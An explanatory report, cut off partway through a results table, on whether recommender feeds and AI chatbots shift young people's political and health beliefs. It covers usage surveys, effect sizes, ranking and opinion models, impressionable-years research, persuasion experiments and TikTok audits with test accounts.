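# Can AI-driven feeds and chatbots shift the beliefs of young people? The evidence and the safeguards

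## How young people get information and what counts as a shift in belief

Two kinds of software now supply much of what young people read and watch about the world. Recommender systems choose and order the posts and videos that appear on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions that people used to type into a search engine or ask a teacher. Researchers, parents and lawmakers want to know whether either kind can systematically change what young people believe about subjects such as politics and health. Here, "young people" means minors (under 18) and young adults (18 to 29). The evidence on minors is thinner, partly because they are much harder to recruit for experiments.

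A feed can closely match a young person's opinions without having influenced them. Suppose a researcher finds that a typical 19-year-old's feed contains three videos hostile to immigration for every friendly one. This establishes only what the software served. The 19-year-old may have scrolled past the videos, disbelieved them, or held the same view for years. Because the software learns from what each person watches, someone already hostile to immigration will tend to receive hostile videos even if no video ever changes anybody's mind. To show influence, a researcher has to compare people who differ only in their feeds, and such people are very hard to find outside an experiment.

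### What feeds and chatbots do

A recommender system narrows a large pool of posts or videos to some hundreds of candidates. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to watch to the end, like, share or comment, which are measurable reactions that platforms call engagement. It combines these estimates into a score (the next section gives the formula), puts the highest scores on top, and records what the user does to inform the next round of estimates. The result is an algorithmic feed. It is usually compared with a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In both feeds, the messages mostly come from other people: friends, news organisations, and creators, also known as influencers, who build a following by posting original content.

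Chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation. A model writes its reply piece by piece, at each step estimating which words should come next given the conversation so far. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that its replies are useful and follow the company's rules.

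The recommender system behind a feed selects among messages that other people wrote and cannot change them, so any influence it has must come from repetition, omission, or making an opinion look more common than it is. A chatbot composes its message for one reader. If that reader objects that a policy would cost too much, the next reply can address cost. But a chatbot usually responds only when someone asks it something, whereas a feed shows political videos to people who opened the app for entertainment. Search engines now combine selection and composition by placing AI-written summaries above their results.

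### How many young people use them

Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) is a survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Roughly nine in ten use YouTube, and about three quarters use it every day. Daily use is 61% for TikTok and 55% for Instagram, and about one in five teenagers say they are on TikTok almost constantly. Chatbots are used by 64% of the teenagers, and about three in ten use them daily. Chatbot use is higher among older teenagers, at 68% of those aged 15 to 17 compared with 57% of those aged 13 and 14.

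News is a less common reason for using these apps. In the same survey, 45% of teenage TikTok users gave getting news as a major or minor reason for using it, compared with 39% on Instagram and 26% on Snapchat (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026, *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*). Entertainment was a reason for 96% of the TikTok users. Since not every teenager uses TikTok, the 45% amounts to between a quarter and a third of all teenagers. But teenagers who open an app only for entertainment may still see a good deal of politics. Chatbots are also used more for finding information in general than for news: 57% of teenagers have used one to search for information, and about one in five have used one to get news (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*).

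Children also start using chatbots well before 13, the official minimum age for the most popular ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026) reports a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which 36% of the 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. The 77% figure and Pew's 64% from a year earlier don't establish a trend, because the two organisations drew different samples and asked different questions.

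Young adults are more open than teenagers about relying on feeds for news. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) draws on an August 2026 survey of 5,166 American adults. The table shows the percentage of each age group that regularly gets news on each platform, counting both users and non-users of the platform.

| Age | Instagram | Facebook | YouTube | TikTok | X | Reddit |
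|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 43 | 40 | 39 | 39 | 18 | 18 |
| 30–49 | 28 | 49 | 38 | 25 | 11 | 12 |
| 50–64 | 15 | 39 | 33 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| 65 and over | 8 | 30 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Young and older adults differ much more in their use of Instagram and TikTok than in their use of Facebook. This matters when interpreting the experiments, because a study of middle-aged Facebook users covers both a different age group and a different mix of platforms. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who regularly get news there rose from 9% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, then slipped to 39% in 2026, which may or may not be the start of a plateau. In 2025, 76% of young adults got news from social media at least sometimes, compared with 28% of people aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *Young Adults and the Future of News*, 2025).

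In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 66% of young adults said they use chatbots, and 31% said they do so daily. While 54% said they use chatbots to search for information, only 15% said they use them to get news, slightly below the 17% among people aged 30 to 49. Another common source is the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 72% of young adults said they read.

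That last figure depends heavily on the wording of the question. In August 2026, Pew asked adults of all ages how often they get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% answered "often" or "sometimes", up from 9% a year before, and another 20% answered "rarely". By this measure, 35% of adults get at least some news from chatbots, whereas in February no age group exceeded 17%. Half a year of growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. More probably, many people who would not list news among their uses of a chatbot will say they occasionally ask one about current events.

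Figures from other countries show the same pattern. In the *Digital News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026), an annual international survey, 52% of people aged 18 to 24 named social media, video platforms or AI chatbots as their main way of getting news, according to the trade publication Press Gazette (2026). Across all ages, 30% named social media and video platforms. Chatbots make up a small part of this so far. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 17% of 18- to 24-year-olds use them for news. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI, and 66% of those aged 16 and 17, as DIGIT reports.

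### Exposure, knowledge, attitude and behaviour

These figures describe contact with feeds and chatbots. Studies of influence measure four outcomes, which public debate often confuses. Exposure is what appears on a person's screen. Knowledge is what the person takes to be fact, rightly or wrongly. An attitude is an evaluation, such as support for a policy or dislike of a party. Behaviour is what the person does, such as voting, donating or getting vaccinated. In everyday speech, "belief" covers both knowledge and attitudes. A shift in belief is a change in either that would not have happened without the feed or chatbot.

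Suppose a 20-year-old lives in a city that is about to vote on rent control. Her feed shows her thirty videos in favour (exposure). She learns from them, correctly, that the measure would cap yearly increases at 3%, or concludes, wrongly, that it would abolish deposits (knowledge). Her support rises from 50 to 55 on a scale from 0 to 100 (attitude). She votes yes (behaviour). Any of these can change without the others. People often learn a fact and keep their opinion, and a video can get a convinced supporter to vote without changing their opinion. A shift in attitude measured five minutes after a video may also be gone a month later.

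Some of the most striking figures about minors measure only their exposure to content, not what they made of it. Our Safer Schools (2026), a British safeguarding service, cites Ofcom's finding that 35% of 11- to 17-year-olds had come across harmful content while scrolling their feeds, whereas 1% had searched for it. This is good evidence that children encounter such content more because of recommender systems than because of their own curiosity.

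### Where a slant can come from

A feed can lean one way for three different reasons. The lean may be a by-product of maximising engagement. If angry posts draw more comments, software that ranks by predicted comments will show more angry posts, and a party whose supporters post angrily will gain reach although nobody at the company intended it. The owner may also have chosen the lean, since a company's staff can write a rule that raises or lowers the ranking of an account, a topic or a point of view. Or outsiders may be exploiting the system. A campaign or a foreign government can learn which posts the ranking promotes, then run networks of fake accounts or pay creators who do not disclose the payment.

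A chatbot's answers can come to favor one side in three ways. The model can pick up a lean from its training text or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers. The company can insert instructions that the user never sees. Outsiders can fill the web with pages written for chatbots to find and repeat. A hidden slant is any consistent lean in the output that the user is not told about, whatever its origin.

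The origin of a slant in a feed makes little difference to the person who sees it, but it determines which remedy could work. Changing the ranking formula can reduce a slant that is a by-product of engagement, but it does nothing about an owner who wants the slant. Outsiders also have difficulty proving the origin, because the same lopsided feed can fit all three explanations.

### How to read an effect size

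The standard way to isolate influence is random assignment. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 adults and toss a coin to decide whether each person gets an algorithmic or a chronological feed for eight weeks. With about 1,000 people in each group, age, income, prior opinions and other traits will be spread almost evenly between the two, including traits nobody thought to measure. At the end, everyone rates their support for rent control from 0 to 100. The algorithmic group averages 52 and the chronological group averages 50.

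The difference, 2 points, is the effect of one feed compared with the other. When one group receives a message and the other receives none, the same subtraction gives the persuasion effect. Researchers report these differences in two units. Percentage points (pp) express the difference between two percentages or, on a scale from 0 to 100, between two average scores. Standard deviations (SD) express the difference relative to the usual spread of answers. If individual answers typically lie about 25 points from the average, the effect is 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08 SD. The conversion between the units depends on that spread. If the researchers had asked a yes-or-no question and found 52% in favour in one group and 50% in the other, the effect would still be 2 percentage points, but only about 0.04 SD, because yes-or-no answers are more spread out.

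By a common rule of thumb in psychology, an effect of about 0.2 SD is small, so 0.08 SD is tiny. Yet a 2-point shift in vote choice can decide a close election. An average shift of 2 points could also mean that everyone moved by 2 points, or that one person in ten moved by 20 and the rest not at all.

People do not always stay in the condition the coin flip assigned them. Suppose half of the algorithmic group switched back to a chronological feed on the first day. The researchers still compare the full groups as originally assigned, and the 2-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being assigned to a condition whether or not the person complied. Dropping the switchers would bias the comparison, since people who reject a feed probably differ from those who keep it. If the feed had no effect on the switchers, it must have moved the other half by 4 points on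 average to produce an overall effect of 2. An intention-to-treat effect therefore tends to understate what a feed does to those who actually use it, but it is a fairly good measure of what happens when a company changes a default setting.

Chance can also affect the result. With 2,000 people and a spread of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to a little over 4. With 20,000 people, the range narrows to between 1.3 and 2.7. Estimates for young people are less precise. If a fifth of the 2,000 participants are under 30, the comparison among them rests on 400 people, and the margin grows to nearly 5 points. A study can therefore report "no difference by age" because it was too small to detect one. This matters because the long-standing impressionable years hypothesis holds that attitudes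 change most easily in late adolescence and early adulthood.

### What each kind of study can show

Theory can explain how a feed or a chatbot might change beliefs, and at what age people might be most open to influence, but not how large the effect is. In audits, researchers or their software use test accounts, also called sock puppets, to pose as users, such as a 13-year-old who likes football. Audits record what these accounts are shown under known conditions, but they can't measure changes in belief because the users aren't real.

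Field experiments on feeds change what real users see for some weeks. They can show cause and effect, though only for the platform, period and change tested, and they cannot measure the effects of ten years of daily use from the age of 12. Studies that get people to follow particular creators show how those creators can influence an audience, but show less about whether a recommender system would have suggested them to the same people. Experiments with persuasive chatbots measure how far a conversation can shift the views of someone who has agreed to have it, not how often such conversations happen in ordinary life. Experiments that hide the slant from participants or repeat the exposure are closer to ordinary use, but even these last only weeks or months.

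Surveys, interviews and voting data provide the most direct evidence about young people, including minors, but they cannot separate the feed's effects from those of everything else that changed in the same years. Tests of safeguards can show whether a label, a warning or a different ranking weakens an effect under the conditions of the study. Evidence from the platforms is usually needed to tell whether a company would keep such a measure running and whether teenagers would leave it switched on.

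## Why feeds might move beliefs and why age might matter

A recommender system that ranks content by engagement could change people's opinions without being designed to, if its ranking favours messages that lean one way and people's views move towards what they repeatedly see. Decades before the first feed, political scientists and psychologists were already studying whether a 17-year-old's views move further than a 50-year-old's.

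### How the ranking formula chooses a video

To turn its estimates of how a user will react to a video into a score, the software multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight, which the company sets, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ could be the probability that the user watches to the end, and w₁ the value the company places on a complete view. Companies also add rules, such as ones that remove spam or stop one account from filling the screen, but a weighted sum like this produces the basic ranking.

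Suppose the software has to rank two videos about rent control, a calm explainer and an angry rant, for a 19-year-old. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Probability, explainer | Probability, rant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Likes | 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Comments | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Shares | 8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Score** | | **0.65** | **0.94** |

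The rant ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to finish it or like it, because the company weights comments and shares heavily. If the company cut both of those weights to 1 and nothing else changed, the explainer would rank higher, with a score of 0.54 to the rant's 0.49.

The sum does not include a video's accuracy or politics, so any political lean it produces is a by-product of the reactions the company rewards. It also counts angry and grateful comments alike, so a teenager who argues with a video may get more videos like it.

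### What repeated exposure could do to an opinion

Put a person's opinion on rent control on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). Call the opinion after t videos x(t), and the average lean of the feed c. In the simplest model of influence, each video closes a small fraction, a, of the gap between the opinion and the feed:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(c − x(t))

Suppose a user starts out neutral, at 0, the feed leans 0.3 in favour, and a is 0.02. These numbers are again made up for illustration. The first video moves the user's opinion to 0.006. After 10 videos it is about 0.05, after 50 it is 0.19, and after 100 it is 0.26. Each video moves the opinion less as it gets closer to the feed's position, and it never passes 0.3.

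On a scale from 0 to 100, that first step is 0.3 points, and all 50 videos together add up to almost 10. An experiment that showed people one video would need more than 100,000 participants to get a margin of error of 0.3 points, if answers have the usual spread of about 25 points. So a feed could in principle have a sizeable total effect even though each video's effect is too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. This also makes the idea hard to refute, which is a reason to be careful with it.

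Real feeds also adapt to the user. Suppose people pay most attention to somewhat stronger versions of what they already think, so the software picks videos twice as far from neutral as the user's current opinion (c = 2x). A user who starts at 0 never moves. One who starts at 0.05 reaches 0.13 after 50 videos, 0.36 after 100 and the end of the scale after about 150. A user who starts at −0.05 moves just as far the other way. With the fixed feed, both users would approach 0.3 and become more alike. An adaptive feed can therefore push people apart without leaning either way on average, and a researcher who averaged over all users would find no shift. If the software matched each user's opinion exactly (c = x), every video would confirm what the user already thought, and nobody in this model would move.

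Users also skip some videos. If our neutral user skips half of them at random, and a skipped video has no effect, the user's opinion after 50 videos is 0.12 instead of 0.19. Skipping selectively has a larger effect. Suppose the lean of 0.3 comes from a feed with 65 videos in favour of rent control for every 35 against. A user who skips half of the favourable videos and none of the others watches slightly more videos against than in favour, and drifts to about −0.02. A record of only the videos served would still show a feed that leans clearly in favour.

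People also have older reasons for their opinions, and friends who share those opinions. The model can represent this with a second term that pulls opinions back towards their starting point. If this pull is as strong as the videos' influence (2% of the distance each time), the neutral user reaches 0.13 after 50 videos, levels off at 0.15, and drifts back towards neutral once the videos stop.

Experiments on persuasion give some support to the assumed direction of movement. Coppock (2016) analysed 20 experiments and found no group, whether defined by demographics or by earlier opinions, that moved away from the information it received. In a later online experiment with about 1,000 Americans, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Democrats and Republicans started far apart, but the article moved both by between half a point and a point on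 a seven-point scale. According to Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, a typical article, video advertisement or summary of a scientific finding moves opinion by about 5 percentage points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remains. It is therefore fair to say that adults who read one persuasive article move slightly towards its message and then partly back.

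The model may describe fifty short clips poorly. In it, the fiftieth clip has the same power as the first, apart from the shrinking gap, but a viewer who has heard an argument ten times may get nothing from hearing it again. A feed can also change what a person sees long afterwards by introducing accounts the person then follows. An experiment with a single message would not detect either effect.

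### What the formal models prove

Computer scientists have studied more elaborate versions of this loop. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a theoretical study from Google DeepMind, treats a user's interest in an item as a dynamical system, meaning a quantity whose next value depends on its present one. It defines a filter bubble as software serving only a limited selection, and an echo chamber as repeated exposure reinforcing a user's interest in either a positive or a negative direction. The paper identifies sets of conditions under which interest will run to an extreme over time, then simulates the loop with artificial users and several standard recommendation algorithms.

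*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) concludes from that work that random exploration and a large pool of candidate items slow the drift. Random exploration means showing some items regardless of the predicted reaction. In the adaptive feed example above, it would add videos from across the scale to a feed that otherwise follows the user outwards.

The proofs hold only under their starting assumptions. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the 2019 analysis treats users and items as independent. Most large recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which picks items for a user based on what similar users liked, so one person's clicks alter another person's feed. The proofs also concern interest rather than belief, and someone may watch ever more videos on a subject without changing their opinion of it.

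Other models deal with opinions directly. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a large population of users who receive personalised content, react to it and change their opinions in response. Some starting distributions of opinion polarised much more readily than others. Many of the stances content could take had little effect on anyone, and viral content reduced polarisation. These results are a corrective to the simple model, in which any lean eventually shifts everyone's opinions.

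*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) includes the platform's own aims in its mathematical model. The modelled platform is rewarded when its recommendations agree with users' opinions, which stands in for engagement, and penalised for polarisation, for moving opinions away from where they would settle without recommendations, and for several other things. The paper finds that the trade-offs between these terms determine whether the system is well behaved or produces pathological opinion dynamics. Recommendations can also do good in similar models. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues showed that suggesting new connections between users can reduce conflict between their opinions. Gehlot and colleagues showed that it can narrow the perception gap,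 the difference between the opinions people see around them and those that people in general hold.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way for companies to predict how a recommender system might shift what users want before they release it. A model trained on users' past behaviour estimates how their preferences would change under a new ranking. The company then compares the result with a standard of "safe" change, such as the users' initial preferences or those they would develop under random recommendations. Finally, it retrains the ranking with a penalty for straying from that standard. In simulation, the penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe standard, and the estimates ranked the systems in the right order. But the simulated users followed a rule borrowed from economics, and real users may not behave the same way.

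The same reservation applies to nearly all of this work, because the researcher chooses a rule for how opinions change and then works out what follows from it. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* criticises earlier models for this reason, since a formula leaves out what people say to one another. The models show that feedback can drive opinions to extremes but doesn't have to, and that the details of the ranking affect the outcome. Only experiments can measure how far each video moves a real person's opinion.

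Age could matter in such a model because young people might shift their beliefs more in response to each message, see more messages, or have fewer settled views to pull their beliefs back afterwards.

### Three hypotheses about age

Political psychologists have three main hypotheses about how openness to attitude change varies over a lifetime. The impressionable years hypothesis is that people are highly open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, but that this openness then falls steeply and stays low. The increasing persistence hypothesis is that openness declines gradually throughout life, so a 50-year-old is harder to persuade than a 30-year-old. The lifelong openness hypothesis is that attitudes stay flexible at any age.

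If the impressionable years hypothesis is right, a lean that someone absorbs from a feed at 19 could last for decades. If people remain open for life, later experience can undo it. If the increasing persistence hypothesis is right, a 13-year-old should be easier to influence than a 19-year-old, whereas the impressionable years hypothesis makes no clear prediction about early adolescence.

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested the first two against each other. They used repeated interviews with the same adults from three American election studies (1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980). Comparing how much each age group's answers changed between interviews would not be enough, because answers also change when people misread a question, pick a number carelessly or have no firm view to report. An age group that makes more of these errors will look more changeable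 than it is.

Repeated interviews make it possible to separate the two. Random error weakens the link between any two interviews by about the same amount, however far apart they are. Real change accumulates, so it weakens the link between the first and third interviews more than the link between neighbouring ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers in neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.48 among both the young and the old (a correlation of 1 would mean that everybody kept exactly the same relative position). Between the first and third interviews, the correlation is 0.38 among the young and 0.46 among the old. Dividing the longer-range correlation by the neighbouring one gives the stability of the underlying attitude from one interview to the next:

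- Young: 0.38 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.79
- Old: 0.46 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.96

Young people's attitudes really changed, whereas the changes in older people's answers were mostly measurement error. The calculation assumes that errors in separate interviews are unrelated and equally large. Krosnick and Alwin's structural equation models generalize this reasoning.

Their results supported the impressionable years hypothesis and contradicted the increasing persistence hypothesis. Attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults. People aged 66 to 83 also gave less consistent answers than the middle-aged, but this came from greater random error, not more attitude change. The studies covered adults of voting age, so they provide no direct evidence about minors, and all the interviews took place long before social media.

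Later researchers have mostly agreed, with reservations. Visser and Krosnick judged that most of the evidence points to high susceptibility in early adulthood and lower susceptibility later, but warned that its methods leave room for other explanations. The pattern also depends on the attitude. Henry and Sears (2009) found that symbolic racism, a form of racial prejudice that people express through political and moral beliefs, was already largely fixed by voting age, became firmer through adulthood and lost some coherence in late life. Most of the formative influence on such an attitude would have to come before 18.

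### Do young people weigh new information more, or meet more of it?

Unstable attitudes in early adulthood have at least two possible causes. Young adults may give new information more weight, or they may encounter more of it because they leave home, start work or university and make new friends within a few years. In the second case, a 45-year-old who went through the same changes as quickly might change their attitudes just as much.

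*Opening "Openness to Change"* uses the Watergate scandal to tell these explanations apart. The scandal forced Richard Nixon to resign as American president in 1974, after two years of news coverage that was very hard to avoid. Young and old faced much the same revelations at the same time, so their exposure was nearly equal. The young were more sensitive to the revelations, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. This suggests that young people give more weight to each piece of information, although people of different ages may not have read the same headlines equally closely. Dinas (2010), in the doctoral thesis *The Impressionable Years*, tested three prominent political events and likewise found much stronger effects among young adults than among older groups.

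Dinas also found in the thesis that growing up with politically active parents can make young people more likely to break with their parents' views, although these children might seem the most likely to keep them. They are used to talking about politics and go on doing so in new company, which exposes them to opposing arguments.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns the killing of George Floyd, a Black man, by a police officer in Minneapolis in May 2020. Bystanders filmed it, the video spread online within hours, and between 15 and 26 million Americans joined the protests that followed. In *Generational Imprinting*, Keskintürk (2026) examined how white Americans' opinion of the police changed, using a survey of about 6,250 people a week that reached some 313,000 white respondents over a year and a half. Opinion of the police fell by 0.36 standard deviations among people aged 18 to 24,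 0.18 among those aged 25 to 34, 0.10 among those aged 35 to 49, and 0.05 among those aged 50 and over.

The event divided young people by party at least as much as it divided them from older people. Young Democrats turned against the police by 0.56 SD and young Independents by 0.36 SD, and both groups still held their new opinions half a year later. Young Republicans also turned against the police at first, but they soon returned to their earlier views, so their average change over the period was close to zero.

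Keskintürk found a similar pattern in repeated interviews from 2016 to 2024 with 1,113 people who kept the same party, out of a panel of 1,507. Among Democrats, those aged 18 to 29 in 2020 had cooled towards the police by 15 points more than older Democrats on a 0-to-100 scale, and 11 points of that gap remained four years later. Among Republicans, the gaps were 8 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

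Keskintürk attributes this to the number of ideas a person already has on a subject. A 60-year-old has decades of older ideas that compete with a new one, so the new one soon fades. A 20-year-old has few, so a new idea may become the basis for later judgments, provided it fits the person's political side. In the model above, this means the pull back towards the starting point is weaker in young people.

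Young people may simply have seen more about Floyd on social media. When Keskintürk matched each young respondent with three older ones who reported similar news sources, including social media, the results largely held. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two people who both report using social media can have very different feeds, and the surveys did not record how many videos anyone watched. Young people were also more likely to name race or policing among the country's most important problems, so they were probably paying more attention. The pandemic and a presidential election in the same year may also have affected the age groups differently.

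Evidence on private events is less consistent than evidence on public ones. *Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years*, which uses a Dutch panel that ran from 2008 to 2025, finds that losing a job in early adulthood made people more favourable to redistribution, but losing one later did not. However, Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, found that unemployment, marriage, parenthood, divorce, a first job and retirement had no substantial effect on political views in Germany, Switzerland and Britain at any age. That analysis included people from the age of 16 and covered 40 measures of opinion, on topics ranging from immigration to trust. The results may differ partly because the Dutch study looked at the attitude that unemployment would most obviously affect. Openness in early adulthood does not mean that every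 experience will change a young person's politics.

### Single messages move young and old by similar amounts

Survey experiments have mostly failed to find that persuasive messages move young people further than older people, as they should if the young give new information more weight. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that young and old respond in the same direction and by about the same amount, as do men and women, Democrats and Republicans, and people with more and less education. Effects sometimes differ between groups, for example 3 percentage points in one and 5 in another, but rarely by enough to matter politically.

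The most systematic test comes from Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*. They took 27 survey experiments that other researchers had run on representative samples of American adults, and a repeat of each on volunteers recruited online, with 101,745 responses in total. Most of the experiments measured how a message affected social or political attitudes. For each experiment, they calculated the effect separately by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology.

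Because each experiment was run twice, Coppock and colleagues could check whether differences between groups were real. If age really matters, for example, a message that appeared to work better on younger adults than on older ones in the original study should do so again in the repeat. But the groups that stood out in the original were mostly not those that stood out in the repeat, and within an experiment, the effects for the various groups were close to the overall average. Across 393 comparisons of the same group in both versions, none showed a clear positive effect in one and a clear negative effect in the other.

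This is good evidence against large differences by age, but no minors took part, and the youngest age band ran from 18 to 39, so it combined people in their impressionable years with people who had left them more than a decade earlier. If 18- to 24-year-olds responded twice as strongly as everyone else and made up a fifth of the band, its average would rise by only a fifth, which would be easy to miss in samples of this size.

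*Popularity or Partisanship?* (Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in the winter of 2020–21 with 803 Americans aged 13 to 17 and 1,000 adults. Each person read four invented tweets, on school prayer, the minimum wage, police shootings and marijuana. The researchers randomly varied whether a tweet took the liberal or the conservative side, whether it named a party, whether it shared a post from a news organisation or an unknown user, and whether it showed high numbers of likes, shares and comments.

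High popularity numbers made no measurable difference to how credible teenagers or adults found a tweet, or to their opinion on the issue, although the researchers had expected popularity to impress teenagers more. The name of a news organisation made no difference either. These results are reassuring about one possible route of influence, but popularity still determines which posts people see, because the ranking formula places popular posts higher.

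Both groups found tweets that contradicted their earlier opinion much less credible. They also placed themselves further from a tweet's position after reading one they disagreed with than after reading one they agreed with, by 0.28 SD among teenagers and 0.36 SD among adults. Arceneaux and colleagues interpret this as movement away from the message, which would contradict Coppock's finding that people rarely move in that direction. But the study had no group that read nothing, so this difference is not a measure of persuasion. A teenager who opposed legal marijuana before reading a tweet in favour of it will usually still oppose it afterwards, and the comparison would count this as distance from the tweet even if the tweet had no effect.

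The teenagers differed from the adults in one respect: when tweets named a party, the gap between tweets they disagreed with and tweets they agreed with was 0.7 points wider on a ten-point scale. Among adults it was 0.2 points wider, which could be due to chance. Even so, the two groups ended up almost equally far from the position of a tweet that both contradicted them and named a party. The distance was 1.4 points greater for teenagers, and 1.3 for adults, than for a tweet that did neither. The teenagers thus reacted to political cues much as the adults did, which fits badly with the idea that adolescents are blank slates.

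### How both findings can be true

The panel studies and the experiments seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Panel studies of stability measure whether people keep their position relative to one another, while persuasion experiments measure how far the average moves. If five of ten 19-year-olds move 10 points to the left over a year and the other five move 10 points to the right, their attitudes are unstable but their average has not moved. Such instability shows that young people are changing their minds for all sorts of reasons, but not that a given message would move them further than it would move their parents.

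The effects of Watergate and of Floyd's killing can't be explained in this way, because the averages did move, and moved more among the young. A difference in how long a change lasts would fit both results. The earlier model, with its invented numbers, can show this if a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old respond identically to each video but only the 50-year-old has settled views that pull the opinion back. After one video, both are at 0.006, and an experiment would correctly report no difference by age. After 50 videos, the 20-year-old is at 0.19 and the 50-year-old at 0.13, and after 200 they are at 0.29 and 0.15. If the videos then stop, the 50-year-old's opinion drifts back to its starting point, while the 20-year-old's stays at 0.29.

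A difference in how much people see would produce a similar gap. If the two respond identically and neither has any pull back, but the 20-year-old sees 100 videos on the subject while the 50-year-old sees 20, they end up at 0.26 and 0.10. Young adults use TikTok and Instagram much more, so this may well explain part of the gap for feeds. It is a weaker explanation for Watergate, when people of all ages were following the same newspapers and broadcasts. People aged 18 to 24 may also respond more strongly to single messages, and experiments with broad age bands may have missed this.

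To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to show the same messages to teenagers, young adults and older adults for months, then question them again long after the messages had stopped. If young people's beliefs shift more only because they see more messages, then less exposure or a more varied feed should remove most of the difference between age groups. If the effects last longer in young people, a few weeks of a slanted feed could matter more at 18 than at 45, even when a survey on the last day finds the same effect at both ages.

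## What audits with test accounts show about young users' feeds

A feed can shift young people's opinions in one direction only if it serves videos that lean that way. Researchers can't inspect the ranking formula of TikTok or YouTube, so they use test accounts to see which videos the feeds serve. The political audits of TikTok described here used accounts with stated ages between 18 and 24. Campaign groups ran most of the accounts that posed as minors, and they were looking for videos about self-harm and body image, not party politics.

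### How an audit works

Suppose researchers want to know whether TikTok favours one side of the argument over rent control. They wipe a phone and open an account with an invented name and a date of birth that makes the user 19. TikTok infers a user's location from the phone's GPS and internet address, so they falsify both. Next they train the account (also called seeding or conditioning) by playing 100 videos in favour of rent control, and train an otherwise identical account with 100 videos against it. They then open the recommended feed on both accounts, using the same rule for how long to watch each video. They record everything TikTok serves and label each video as for, against or unrelated. In recent audits, language models do most of the labelling, and people check a sample.

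The last step is to compare the result with a baseline. Suppose 60% of the rent control videos shown to the first account are in favour, and 80% of those shown to the second are against. TikTok is then showing opponents a larger share of videos that agree with them than it shows supporters. But if the app has more videos against rent control, or if those videos are more popular, an algorithm that favours neither side would produce the same gap. Researchers therefore add other baselines, such as an account with no training, or an estimate of what the feed would contain if videos were chosen by popularity alone. Training accounts on a harmless subject such as cooking can show whether the platform treats political interests differently from others.

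### TikTok before the 2024 American election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an audit of this kind that ran from 30 April to 11 November 2024. Each week the researchers opened 21 new accounts, all with a stated age of 22 to 24. In each of New York (reliably Democratic), Texas (reliably Republican) and Georgia (a swing state), they trained three accounts on Democratic videos and three on Republican ones. Three more accounts in Georgia had no training.

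To train an account, the researchers had it spend a day watching up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. They had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes. For the next six days, the account watched ten recommended videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each.

Of 567 attempts, 323 produced enough data. Some accounts were caught by TikTok's bot detection, and others lost their internet connection. The Texas phones went offline for part of late July and August, according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own description of the project. The outage came just after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, but the skew also appeared in the two states where recording continued.

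The successful runs yielded 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos. Only 23% of the videos had an English transcript. Three language models read each of these transcripts and voted on whether the video was political and which party it supported or attacked. The researchers found that the videos with transcripts resembled a sample of those without, but the method still misses any political message that a video conveys through pictures or music.

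Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more videos from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did from theirs. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican-trained accounts did. The table shows the breakdown of opposing videos in percentages.

| Type of opposing video | Democratic-trained accounts | Republican-trained accounts |
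|---|---|---|
| Praises the other party | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Attacks the account's own party | 14.2 | 5.8 |

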